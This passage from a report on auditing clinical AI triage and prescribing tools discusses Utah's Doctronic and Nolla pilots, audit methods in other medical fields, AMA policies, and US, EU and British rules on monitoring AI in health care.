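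After members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about other kinds of risk in the drug list, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, along with the rest of its class. It also proposed that the AI ask several questions before renewing certain blood thinners. These would cover signs of bleeding, including in the brain, newly started drugs that interact with the blood thinners, such as aspirin, and recent or planned invasive procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. A pharmacist can spot the risk from flecainide by reading the list, but a sample of 250 patients might not include anyone who takes it.

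### The independent review and the pilot's status

After about three months, Utah had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between its AI and the physicians, and rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to break the system found potential weaknesses that a random sample of ordinary patients would be unlikely to reveal, because few patients try to trick the software.

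The monthly reports are the most useful part of the arrangement for other states to copy. Doctronic must report the number of renewals accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each. The separate rates matter because an overall rate could hide poor agreement on accepted renewals. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, and include excerpts from a random sample of cases.

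In March, Stanford Law School noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment. By June, the state was considering outside auditors to help it develop a standard auditing process, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Fierce Healthcare then reported that the state had started an independent review, but gave no results. Until an outside team rereads a sample of the cases, the 91% figure is an assessment of the product by the company's own physicians.

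The pilot was still in phase one after about seven months. The state had refused the licensing board's request to suspend it, on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal. The published agreement rates therefore come from full review and can't show how well monthly sampling would work. They also measure the AI only as it was in those months. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would reduce needless escalations but could also let through more patients who need a physician, and the company would need new reviews to find out whether it had.

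The agreement was for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to 12 more. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* reported in November 2026 that Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from its list.

### Utah's newer pilots

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne and prescribes a cream or gel. Unlike Doctronic's system, it can start a patient on a new drug.

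Under Nolla's contract, the AI can move to a phase with less oversight only if it agrees with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients it must send to a physician because they don't qualify for the drug (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Doctronic's contract lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% minimum with a rate of 91% and meet it with 97%, so a contract that sets a minimum also has to define what counts as agreement.

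Physicians review prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before the pharmacy gets them. They review prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly, after the AI has sent them, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The AI must not miss any hard stops, but 100 patients may include very few. If there are five, an AI that misses a fifth of hard stops would still catch all five about a third of the time. The state could test the AI on a few hundred written cases with known hard stops before letting it prescribe alone.

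Nolla's reviews are also somewhat more independent. HealthDay reports that the company met with the licensing board before it got approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state has separately signed agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health to test AI tools and report back. Officials say third-party evaluators will help with oversight, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

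### Blinded review at Penda Health

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, came closer to the triage clinic's review method. An AI tool checked some clinicians' work during visits and warned them of possible mistakes, while other clinicians worked without it. Afterwards, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

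Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These are relative reductions, so a diagnostic error rate of 25 in every 100 visits would fall to 21. The study did not show a significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

The blinding made the comparison between the groups fairer, but an acuity audit needs raters who haven't seen the clinician's decision. The raters judged decisions that the clinicians had already written down, so a confident diagnosis in the notes could sway them in either group. In the triage clinic's audit, physicians choose a level before they see anyone else's. The notes could also favour the tool. If it prompted a clinician to record that a child had no stiff neck, raters might think the examination was more careful when only the note had improved.

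OpenAI helped run the study and made the underlying model. The study measured the care that clinicians gave with AI support, not the accuracy of an AI acting alone, and it ended when the researchers had their answer. A continuing audit would have to draw a new random sample every month to detect whether a later version of the model gave worse advice. Still, 108 physicians reviewed 5,666 visits, an average of at least 52 each, which shows that blinded review of a large random sample is feasible in ordinary primary care.

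### Eye screening in England and Scotland

English diabetic eye screening sends a second grader all the images in which the first grader found disease and at least 10% of those marked normal. At a service where 70% of people have no retinopathy, the second grader would get about 70 normal image sets and 300 with disease for every 1,000 people screened. Mixing the two groups helps to hide the first grader's answer, but the second grader may come to expect disease because about four in five of the image sets already have a finding.

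Checking 10% of the normal images helps judge the graders, but it would miss most of the patients they wrongly reassured. If the first grader missed disease in seven of the 700 people marked normal, the second grader would see, on average, fewer than one of those seven. The triage clinic's random sample has the same limitation.

Scotland's programme is closer to an audit of AI triage. For years it has used software for the first reading, to separate images that look normal from those a human grader needs to examine, and it has kept checking the software's results. A wrong "normal" is similar to wrongly telling a patient to stay at home, because in both cases no clinician may look at her until something else brings her back.

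Eye screening is still much easier to audit than acuity assessment. A photograph contains nearly everything the software used, and another grader can examine the same image months later. The patient is also due back for another screening, which may show disease the software missed. The woman with the aching back had no next appointment, and the AI's questions determined what the reviewers could learn about her.

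### Rescreening cervical smears

Federal regulation 42 CFR 493.1274 requires US laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears that their screeners read as negative. A supervisor or another qualified person rechecks them. The 10% must include cases picked at random and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The laboratory can't release the results of these cases until the recheck is complete.

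That last requirement protects the women whose slides are in the sample, as phase one does in Utah, but it doesn't protect the others. Suppose screeners read 10,000 smears as negative and missed an abnormality in 50 of them. A 10% random recheck would include about five of the 50. If the second reader catches 80% of abnormalities, she finds four, and the other 46 women are still wrongly told that their smears are negative.

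Adding high-risk patients should raise the yield, but the laboratory must then weight the results, as the triage clinic does, to estimate the error rate for all its negative smears. It can do that only if it recorded how it chose each slide.

The rule doesn't require blinding, and blinding is difficult because the recheck includes only slides already called negative. The second reader knows the first reader's answer before she looks. After hundreds of normal slides in a row, she may also stop expecting abnormalities. A laboratory could mix in slides with known abnormalities, like the triage clinic's seeded cases.

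The same regulation also requires a targeted review when a woman has a new high-grade abnormality or cancer. The laboratory must reread her negative smears from the previous five years, if it still has them. If the reread changes what she needs now, the laboratory must tell her physician and correct the report. This kind of review resembles the clinic's review of patients who later went to an emergency department. It is good at finding misses, but a reader who knows about the cancer is prone to hindsight bias.

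### Peer review in radiology

Radiologists often check each other's work as part of their normal reading. In RADPEER, a programme run by the American College of Radiology, a radiologist reading a new scan compares it with an older one and scores a colleague's report on the older scan. A low score means the two agree, and higher scores mean the colleague missed something a radiologist should usually have caught. This takes little extra time because the radiologist has to open the older scan anyway.

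The reviewer sees the colleague's report, which can bias the reviewer towards agreeing with it. The reviewer may also know the colleague and score more leniently out of friendship, or may see from the new scan how the disease developed and score more harshly. Patients who come back for more scans are also not a random sample, so the rate of disagreement may not apply to patients who had only one scan.

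Blinded rereading can find much more disagreement than open peer review. Hani Abujudeh and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital reported in 2010 that experienced radiologists, rereading abdominal CT scans without the original reports, had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' readings and 32% of their own. Leniency can't explain the second figure, because these radiologists had no colleague to protect. A hospital that saw only a low disagreement rate from open peer review might wrongly conclude that its radiologists rarely differ. But the 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of the original reports were wrong, because some of the errors must have been in the rereading.

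### Audits of human triage

Emergency departments and telephone services audited triage long before AI could triage patients. In the Manchester Triage System, a nurse chooses a chart for the patient's main complaint and works down its list of warning signs to assign one of five urgency levels. An auditor reads the record and checks whether the nurse chose a suitable chart, applied the signs correctly and assigned the level they indicate. NHS Pathways, the software behind England's 111 telephone service, gives call handlers scripted questions, and auditors listen to recordings of the calls. Emergency dispatch centres that use standard protocols audit calls in much the same way.

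These audits are the closest in subject to the triage clinic's because they also review decisions about urgency, but they mainly check whether the person followed the procedure. If a script has no question about pain between the shoulder blades, a call handler who reads out every question correctly and advises rest at home could get full marks even though the caller is having a heart attack. An AI that applies the same rules without deviation would get full marks on every call. The physicians in an acuity audit have to decide what the patient needed without assuming that the script was right.

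Auditors of human triage usually know what the nurse or call handler decided, because the decision is in the record or on the recording. This is sensible for coaching, since a supervisor has to hear the conversation to tell a call handler that she interrupted the caller. But recordings are a poor basis for estimating under-triage, because hearing the advice can anchor the auditor's own judgement of how urgent the case was.

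The same number of reviews also provides more evidence about a single AI than about each member of a large staff. Suppose a telephone service with 100 call handlers reviews three calls by each of them every month. Three calls are very little evidence about one person, so a careless handler could go unnoticed for a long time. If a single AI answered all the calls, all 300 reviews would be evidence about it. The service could use the staff hours it already spends on call audits, but it would need physicians for at least some of the reviews and would have to remove the AI's advice from the files before anyone read them.

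## What the AMA, other professional bodies and regulators have asked for

No professional body or regulator seems to require the kind of audit the triage clinic runs. Many want hospitals or AI companies to monitor clinical AI, and a few specify part of the method, such as how often to check. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organization in the United States, has published many documents on the subject. They are easy to misquote because some are adopted policy, some are advice and some are only proposals.

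The AMA's House of Delegates votes on policy. An adopted policy commits the AMA to argue for it, for instance in Congress, but doesn't bind hospitals or AI companies. The AMA also publishes guidance for hospitals and physicians, who don't have to follow it. A resolution submitted by a member or section becomes AMA policy only if the delegates adopt it.

### Adopted policy up to 2025

*Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) reprints the AMA's main policies on AI, which the AMA calls "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should support physicians. Under the 2019 policy, H-480.939, oversight should depend on how much harm and benefit a system could bring. Insurers should also refuse to pay for AI whose contract forbids customers to disclose flaws, malfunctions or harm to patients. Such a contract could stop the triage clinic from publishing its missed emergencies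 or warning other clinics about the 1 March update.

A longer AMA policy, H-480.931, came out of the November 2024 report *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. The report warned that generative AI tools were largely unregulated unless they counted as medical devices, and that a language model might answer the same case differently from one day to the next. Under the policy, developers should give buyers a long list of facts before the sale. Two of them concern the period after the sale: the external validation that will track the model's performance over time, including drift, and the developer's post-market surveillance.

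This is a duty to disclose, and a vendor could meet it by stating that it reviews customer complaints every quarter. The buyer would at least know that nobody was looking for errors that patients don't complain about. If a vendor discloses nothing, the policy's only advice is for buyers to think carefully about whether to use the product.

Under another clause of H-480.931, which may matter more to a clinic, health care institutions should not use AI that introduces risks beyond their ability to mitigate. On a strict reading, a clinic with no way of finding missed emergencies should not let an AI send patients home. The AMA has not stated this, and a clinic could argue that a nurse's phone line is enough mitigation.

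In June 2025, AMA delegates called on organizations that use AI, as well as those that build it, to monitor a system's safety, effectiveness, accuracy and reliability throughout its life, with governance in proportion to the potential harm (Robeznieks, 2025, *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*). At the same meeting, they decided that only independent third parties should judge whether an AI is "explainable", meaning that a qualified person can understand and act on its account of how it reached an answer. The monitoring clause doesn't require an independent third party, so a vendor may still measure its own error rate.

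### Two clauses from June 2026

At their June 2026 meeting, the delegates adopted two clauses that supporters of audits are likely to cite, and the clauses cover different products.

One AMA policy concerns AI that works autonomously or semiautonomously in diagnosis, prescribing, care management or other functions. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that the AMA will seek laws requiring such tools to work at the direction of the treating physician and have "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy". The policy began as a resolution from Texas, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

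An AI that assigns acuity without a clinician's approval would probably fall under this clause. But the data need only be "auditable", and the triage clinic's stored records would meet that condition even if no physician ever opened a file. The condition about the treating physician is harder to meet, because no physician was treating the woman with the aching back for her symptoms when she typed them in.

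The other clause does require audits, at least once a year and again whenever the AI model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially. Henry places this clause among the policies on health plans' use of AI to deny or reduce coverage. The AMA's press release also puts it in a passage about coverage decisions. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* instead lists it under clinical decision support, which would extend it to tools that advise physicians.

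The AMA's clause on yearly audits covers any AI tool "used for clinical review", which probably explains the confusion about its scope. In insurance, clinical review means checking whether a treatment is medically justified, so the clause applies to software that an insurer uses to deny payment for a back scan. The AMA's own account does not extend the clause to AI that tells a patient with back pain to rest at home, so it does not support the claim that the AMA wants yearly audits of all clinical AI.

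These audits would also have a different purpose, which is to check that a tool reflects current guidelines and standards of care. An auditor could do much of that by comparing the tool's rules with the guidelines, without reading any patient files. But a triage AI can contain all the right rules and still fail to recognise a heart attack described as "sick and sweaty since breakfast".

Yearly audits alone would be too infrequent for triage. Suppose the clinic audited every January and the March update doubled the under-triage rate from 2% to 4%. The AI would under-triage about 1,900 additional patients before the next audit. The clause's requirement for an extra audit after a material change is therefore more useful than its yearly requirement, but it works only if the vendor announces the change.

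A Texas law, SB 815, already gives the state's insurance department the power to audit health plans' algorithms. The Texas Medical Association's account of the law mentions no equivalent power over hospitals' triage tools.

### A proposal to review every patient

The most demanding proposal comes from Matthew Gold, a physician who submitted a resolution to the AMA's Organized Medical Staff Section in April 2026. Gold proposed that hospital physicians meet regularly, for example weekly, biweekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations since the last meeting. They would also review proposed treatments and any delayed consequences of earlier care.

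The resolution is a proposal, and Henry's account of the policies adopted in June doesn't include it. That account covers only highlights, so the omission doesn't prove that the delegates rejected the idea, but the resolution shouldn't be cited as an AMA position.

Reviewing every patient could find nearly all the endangered patients whom a random sample misses. Because the proposal also considers delayed consequences, it would include patients who later went to an emergency department. It also builds on existing AMA policy. HealthExec's *Medical staff must have a say in what AI is adopted* reports that the AMA holds that a hospital's organized medical staff should help choose and implement its AI.

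The number of patients makes this difficult. With 10,000 encounters a month at six minutes each, reading every file once would take 1,000 physician hours and cost $150,000, about 11 times as much as the clinic's whole audit. A two-hour weekly meeting would instead give the physicians about three seconds for each patient. A hospital that uses AI to draft notes or summarise charts might have to include almost everyone it treats.

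The method would also give biased results, because physicians at the meeting would know the outcomes and hear one another's opinions before forming their own. 300 blinded readings give a better estimate of the error rate than 10,000 hurried, unblinded ones. The meeting could still be useful for discussing cases the audit has already found, such as the month's confirmed missed emergencies.

A resolution from another section, which the AMA (2026) received in March, went further. It called for model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing and care management, and to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) from opening the way to independent licences for AI. The milder policy that the delegates adopted in June sets conditions for autonomous tools and calls for a study of how states might regulate or license them.

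### Guidance on monitoring

For a hospital that wants instructions rather than principles, the AMA has a governance toolkit. Henry (2025), in *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What's next?*, summarises its five monitoring steps:

1. Write a monitoring plan with measures of the tool's effectiveness and routine checks on its output.
2. Assign a team that includes at least a clinical champion, a data scientist or statistician, and an administrative leader.
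3. Check for new research, guidelines and regulations.
4. Carry out the monitoring, which includes collecting users' feedback and regularly auditing the tool's output.
5. Report concerns to the developer and tell users what the monitoring has found.

A triage clinic that followed these steps would have most of the organizational structure an audit needs, but it would still have to decide what "regularly audit the tool's output" means. The phrase could cover a statistician reading ten chats a year or the invented clinic's 300 blinded reviews a month. The clinical champion is also an awkward choice of reviewer, because people who champion a tool want it to succeed.

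Henry quotes Margaret Lozovatsky, the AMA's chief medical information officer, on why monitoring has to continue after launch. She gives the example of a mortality index that feeds into an AI tool. If the inputs to the index change, the information clinicians receive changes too, and they may make different decisions without knowing why.

The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025, updated February 2026), produced with members of a group of 21 specialty societies, helps physicians question vendors before buying. It advises buyers to ask whether the vendor, the customer or both will monitor the tool, and to treat a vague answer as a warning sign. It also advises them to ask what the developer used as the correct answer in testing, such as a biopsy or an expert panel, and to be wary of a single headline figure such as accuracy. A clinic that asked these questions would be less likely to be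 misled by a claim such as "98% agreement with physicians".

The guide's specialty examples show why no single monitoring rule would suit all triage tools. In its emergency medicine example, triage tools should favour sensitivity, the share of true emergencies they catch, even if this means more false alarms. The limits in the Verily study likewise allowed much more over-triage than under-triage. The audit would still need its separate sample of emergency referrals to detect excessive over-triage.

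The software in the radiology example moves a scan up the queue and notifies the stroke team, but a physician must still read every scan. If the software ranks a brain bleed too low, the radiologist will probably find it later, and the hospital can count the error. No physician checked the chatbot's advice to the woman at home, so a symptom chatbot needs a physician audit more than a radiology worklist does.

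In August 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) released a framework on the physician's role in AI. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists five responsibilities, including ensuring that AI is implemented safely, effectively and equitably. That responsibility gives physicians a reason to take part in audits, but the article doesn't describe how to conduct one.

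### Earning and keeping authority

On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a framework for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence. The framework's central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Triage is one of the functions it names. The National Law Review published a summary of the framework co-written by Aarathi Kallur.

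The framework has four questions, which the invented clinic could answer as follows.

| Question | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|
| What does the AI do? | Assigns one of four levels to adults who type in their symptoms |
| What shows that it can, and what happens if it fails? | The monthly audit; a patient having a heart attack may stay at home |
| What may it do, and under what oversight? | Advise patients directly, unless the CUSUM score reaches 4 |
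| Who is responsible? | The medical director for pausing the AI, the vendor for faults in the software |

This framework comes closest, of everything the AMA has published, to the logic of a continuing audit. The AMA recommends frequently reviewing the answers on evidence and oversight, through monitoring and reassessment. If an AI's authority depends on its performance in use, somebody has to measure that performance, and for acuity that has to involve physicians. The framework could also support giving an AI more freedom, since a long run of good results might justify less oversight.

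But the principle can't settle a dispute without numbers. A vendor whose AI misses one emergency in five could cite 98% agreement as demonstrated performance. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that the framework sets no requirements for physicians or developers, though the AMA says the questions will guide its work on liability, licensure and regulation.

### Liability and the medical boards

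In the AMA's newest policy, delegates agreed on 9 November 2026 to seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. They also agreed that when a defective AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician.

If legislators followed this policy, audit results would become more valuable as evidence. Suppose the woman with the aching back sued the vendor. One wrong answer might not show that the product was defective, because every triage method misses some emergencies. She would have much stronger evidence if an audit showed that misses among patients with spreading pain rose sharply after the vendor deleted a line from the prompt. The audit would also show what the clinic knew and when, which gives the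 clinic a motive either to act quickly or not to audit.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license physicians, convened a workgroup in early October to draft recommendations on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct physician supervision. KFF reports that a draft is due within weeks or months and that the final version won't be binding, although state boards and legislators could use it. On 12 November, AMA and FSMB (2026) released the proceedings of a joint forum on AI accountability, with priorities for oversight, liability and workforce training. The proceedings record a discussion, so they have less standing than a vote of the delegates.

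### What physicians told the AMA

In the AMA's 2026 survey of 2,051 US physicians, 66% wanted a trusted entity to validate an AI tool's safety and efficacy, along with continuous monitoring, before they would readily adopt it (TechTarget, *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*, 2026). Only assurances about data privacy ranked higher, at 70%. Physicians also wanted post-market surveillance that includes adverse event reports and technology audits.

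The AMA's own release (2026) gives higher figures for what seem to be the same topics, 88% for validation and 86% for privacy. These might include physicians who called them somewhat important as well as those who called them very important. The release also gives a higher share of physicians who use AI, 81% compared with 72% in TechTarget's article, perhaps because the two count different uses.

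The 66% figure doesn't show that physicians support blinded review. The survey item combined validation, a trusted entity and monitoring, so a physician who cared only about validation before launch might have chosen it. Physicians who want AI monitored also may not want to spend 15 hours a month reviewing charts themselves. Many do want some part in these decisions, since 55% want their organization to consult them about AI and another 30% want responsibility for implementing it.

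### Hospitals, accreditors and radiologists

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources to use, which signs should trigger a closer look, and how users affect results. The agency said the request was a basis for discussion, not a statement of what it expected from companies.

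The American Hospital Association (AHA) was among those who replied, according to its later response to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In that later response, the AHA urged HHS to build on existing AI frameworks, avoid redundant rules, remove regulatory barriers and ensure that AI is safe and effective. Gold's resolution quotes another AHA recommendation to HHS, for standards requiring AI developers to ensure the "ongoing integrity" of their tools after development. The AHA also wants clinicians in the decision loop for algorithms that may affect access to care.

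The AHA and the AMA agree that someone should keep checking the software, but the AHA recommends making developers responsible, while the AMA's toolkit explains how health care organizations can do the monitoring themselves. Monitoring acuity levels requires both developers and hospitals, because the developer knows when the software changes, and the hospital has the records and the physicians who can judge whether a level was right.

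The AMA has called on the FDA to adopt risk-based oversight of generative AI, in a release titled *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*. It says this would protect patients while supporting innovation in medical devices.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. One of its seven elements is continuing quality monitoring, with more attention to tools that more directly influence decisions about patients. Another is the "voluntary, blinded reporting" of safety events. "Blinded" here means that reports omit who was involved so that hospitals can share incidents confidentially, not that reviewers can't see the AI's answer. The guidance is voluntary, although hospitals tend to take an accreditor's advice seriously.

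Radiologists have gone further in building shared monitoring. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI that lets imaging departments compare an AI's results with radiologists' reports and with results from other sites. A small hospital can use it to find out that its tool is doing worse than the same tool elsewhere, which it might never notice from its own few cases. But if radiologists saw the AI's result before writing their reports, anchoring would make the AI look better than it is. Online triage also has no such reports to compare with.

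AMA chief executive John Whyte wrote in an op-ed about Utah's prescribing pilot, quoted by Henry, that patients must be able to trust that AI is subject to "meaningful oversight". Few people would disagree, but it is harder to decide how much oversight each tool should get.

### The case for doing less

A hospital may use dozens of AI tools. Auditing 40 of them the way the triage clinic does would cost about $534,000 a month, or $6.4 million a year, mostly for physicians' time. Some of those physicians would be auditing software that suggests billing codes while patients waited for appointments. Requiring the same audit for every tool could therefore harm more patients than it protects.

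The AMA has supported risk-based surveillance since 2019. A hospital could rank its tools by how badly an error could hurt a patient, whether anyone would catch it first, and whether the right answer would become known without an audit. A tool that drafts discharge notes might get a quarterly spot check, because a physician should read each note before signing it. The hypothetical triage AI ranks as high-risk on all three criteria.

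Small clinics can also object to the cost, since the same 300 reviews would cost a clinic with 1,000 encounters a month about $13 per encounter, compared with $1.34 at the invented clinic. A uniform national requirement might push small clinics to drop useful tools or hand the audit to the vendor. They could instead pool their cases with other clinics that run the same software version, and report one shared error rate along with each clinic's own missed emergencies.

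Risk-based rules can also become an excuse not to audit. A vendor might classify its triage chatbot as low risk because it "only provides information", and a clinic that had already paid for it might readily agree. The people who set the risk level also may not know the risk, as hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model discovered. Risk-based surveillance is still the right approach, but the default should be a physician audit for any AI whose advice can keep a patient at home without a clinician seeing her first. A hospital could reduce the audit after a year or two of good results.

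### Who pays

The invented clinic's audit costs $13,350 a month, and none of the policies described here specifies who should pay for such an audit. The AMA opposes making physicians bear the costs of acquiring, implementing and maintaining AI without sufficient payment. An audit could reasonably count as maintenance, but the AMA's policy doesn't mention audits of this kind.

There is a good case for charging the vendor for the audit, because it profits from each sale, can spread the cost across many customers, and can fix the software. Under the AMA's 2019 policy, liability should similarly fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. But a vendor that pays for the audit may choose lenient reviewers. A clinic could avoid this by adding a fixed audit fee to the purchase contract and hiring the reviewers itself.

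Vendors can reply that they don't control how a clinic uses their product. If the clinic fails to connect the AI to patients' medication lists, the resulting under-triage is largely the clinic's fault. The clinic also saves money when the AI does work that nurses did, and could spend part of the savings on checking the AI.

Insurers and Medicare are the remaining candidates, and they are starting to pay for AI services. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes an AMA proposal for codes that would let hospitals bill for analyses algorithms produce without a physician at the point of care. Medicare has proposed a temporary payment category for clinical AI tools. Nursing organizations object that the AMA's codes would generate income from algorithms' work while bedside nurses still couldn't bill separately for theirs.

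Neither proposal, as the article describes it, pays for audits, but the billing system could. The AMA uses temporary codes to collect data on how well a new technology works before it considers a permanent code. Insurers could make an audited error rate part of that data and include the cost of the audit in the price they pay. An AI company that wanted a permanent code would then have a reason to welcome physician audits.

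### What the law requires now

#### United States

Federal duties depend first on whether the tool is a medical device. In *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device rules for software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a clinician. A chatbot that interprets a patient's own words and sends her home goes well beyond a checklist, but its maker might argue otherwise.

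If the tool is a regulated device, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, generally within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals and some other facilities must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but physicians' offices are exempt. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database. It can also order a manufacturer to run a surveillance study of certain devices.

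These duties start when somebody learns of an event, and neither the clinic nor the vendor had learned of the woman's heart attack. An audit could uncover such an event. Once the clinic's physicians confirm a missed emergency and the coordinator learns that the patient was seriously harmed, the clinic has to consider whether the law requires a report.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software counts as a device. No binding rule on real-world monitoring seems to have followed the agency's request for comment.

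The AMA's 2024 report describes a federal rule that bans discrimination by clinical algorithms and requires physicians, hospitals and others who use AI to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such harm. The AMA supported the ban but opposed creating new liability for physicians. A clinic that sampled 100 Spanish-language encounters and compared their under-triage rate with the rate for all other encounters would have good evidence of its efforts, though the rule doesn't prescribe that method.

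States have been more active on AI than Congress. According to a count cited by KFF, legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI-related measures in 2026, and 108 had become law by mid-October. Eight states limited insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based on AI alone, and at least five restricted AI in mental health care. California required health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. That could protect a nurse who overrides the AI's triage level, but it does little for a patient who never speaks to a nurse. None of the laws that KFF describes requires a hospital to audit a triage tool.

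#### European Union and Great Britain

European device law already requires more active surveillance. Manufacturers must systematically collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life, and correct problems. They must also report serious incidents, as in the United States.

The EU AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage. Providers will have to run a monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data over the product's lifetime. Hospitals that use these systems will have to monitor how they operate and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents.

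The EU has postponed those duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices. Meanwhile, medical device manufacturers must still follow device law.

In Great Britain, stronger surveillance rules for medical devices took effect in June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, gather and review information from users, and report serious incidents to the regulator, generally within 15 days and sooner in the most serious cases.

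The European and British rules suit triage better than a system that relies on reports, because they require manufacturers to look for problems. But a manufacturer could do this by surveying users, reading complaints and searching the medical literature, all of which would miss an under-triaged patient who went to another hospital. A regulator could close this gap without setting detailed statistical rules, by requiring manufacturers to estimate the under-triage rate from a random sample and letting them choose and justify the sample's size.

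### How the documents compare

Utah's agreement with Doctronic is more specific than any document in this table. The entries for the AMA's toolkit and its agentic AI framework are based on Henry's and Kallur's summaries.

| Document | Status | Random sampling | Blinding | Physician reviewers | Frequency | Sample size | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA policy H-480.931 (2024) | Adopted policy | No | No | No | "Ongoing" | No | Developer informs buyers |
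| AMA governance toolkit (2025) | Guidance | No | No | Clinical champion on the team | "Regularly" | No | Developer and users informed |
| AMA evaluation guide (2025, updated 2026) | Guidance | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AMA clause on autonomous tools (June 2026) | Adopted policy | No | No | No | No | No | "Transparent" data |
| AMA clause on clinical review tools (June 2026) | Adopted policy | No | No | No | Yearly and after material changes | No | "Transparently audited" |
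| Gold's resolution (April 2026) | Proposal | No, all patients | No | Yes | Regular, e.g. weekly to monthly | All patients | No |
| AMA agentic AI framework (October 2026) | Guidance | No | No | No | Frequent | No | No |
| Joint Commission and CHAI (2025) | Voluntary guidance | No | No | No | Continuing, scaled to risk | No | Confidential incident reports |
| FDA device reporting | Binding for regulated devices | No | No | No | After a reportable event | No | Many reports public |
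| EU device law | Binding | No | No | No | Continuous | No | No general duty to publish audit results |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Due December 2027 and August 2028 | No | No | No | Continuous | No | No general duty to publish audit results |
| British device rules (2025) | Binding | No | No | No | Continuous | No | No general duty to publish audit results |
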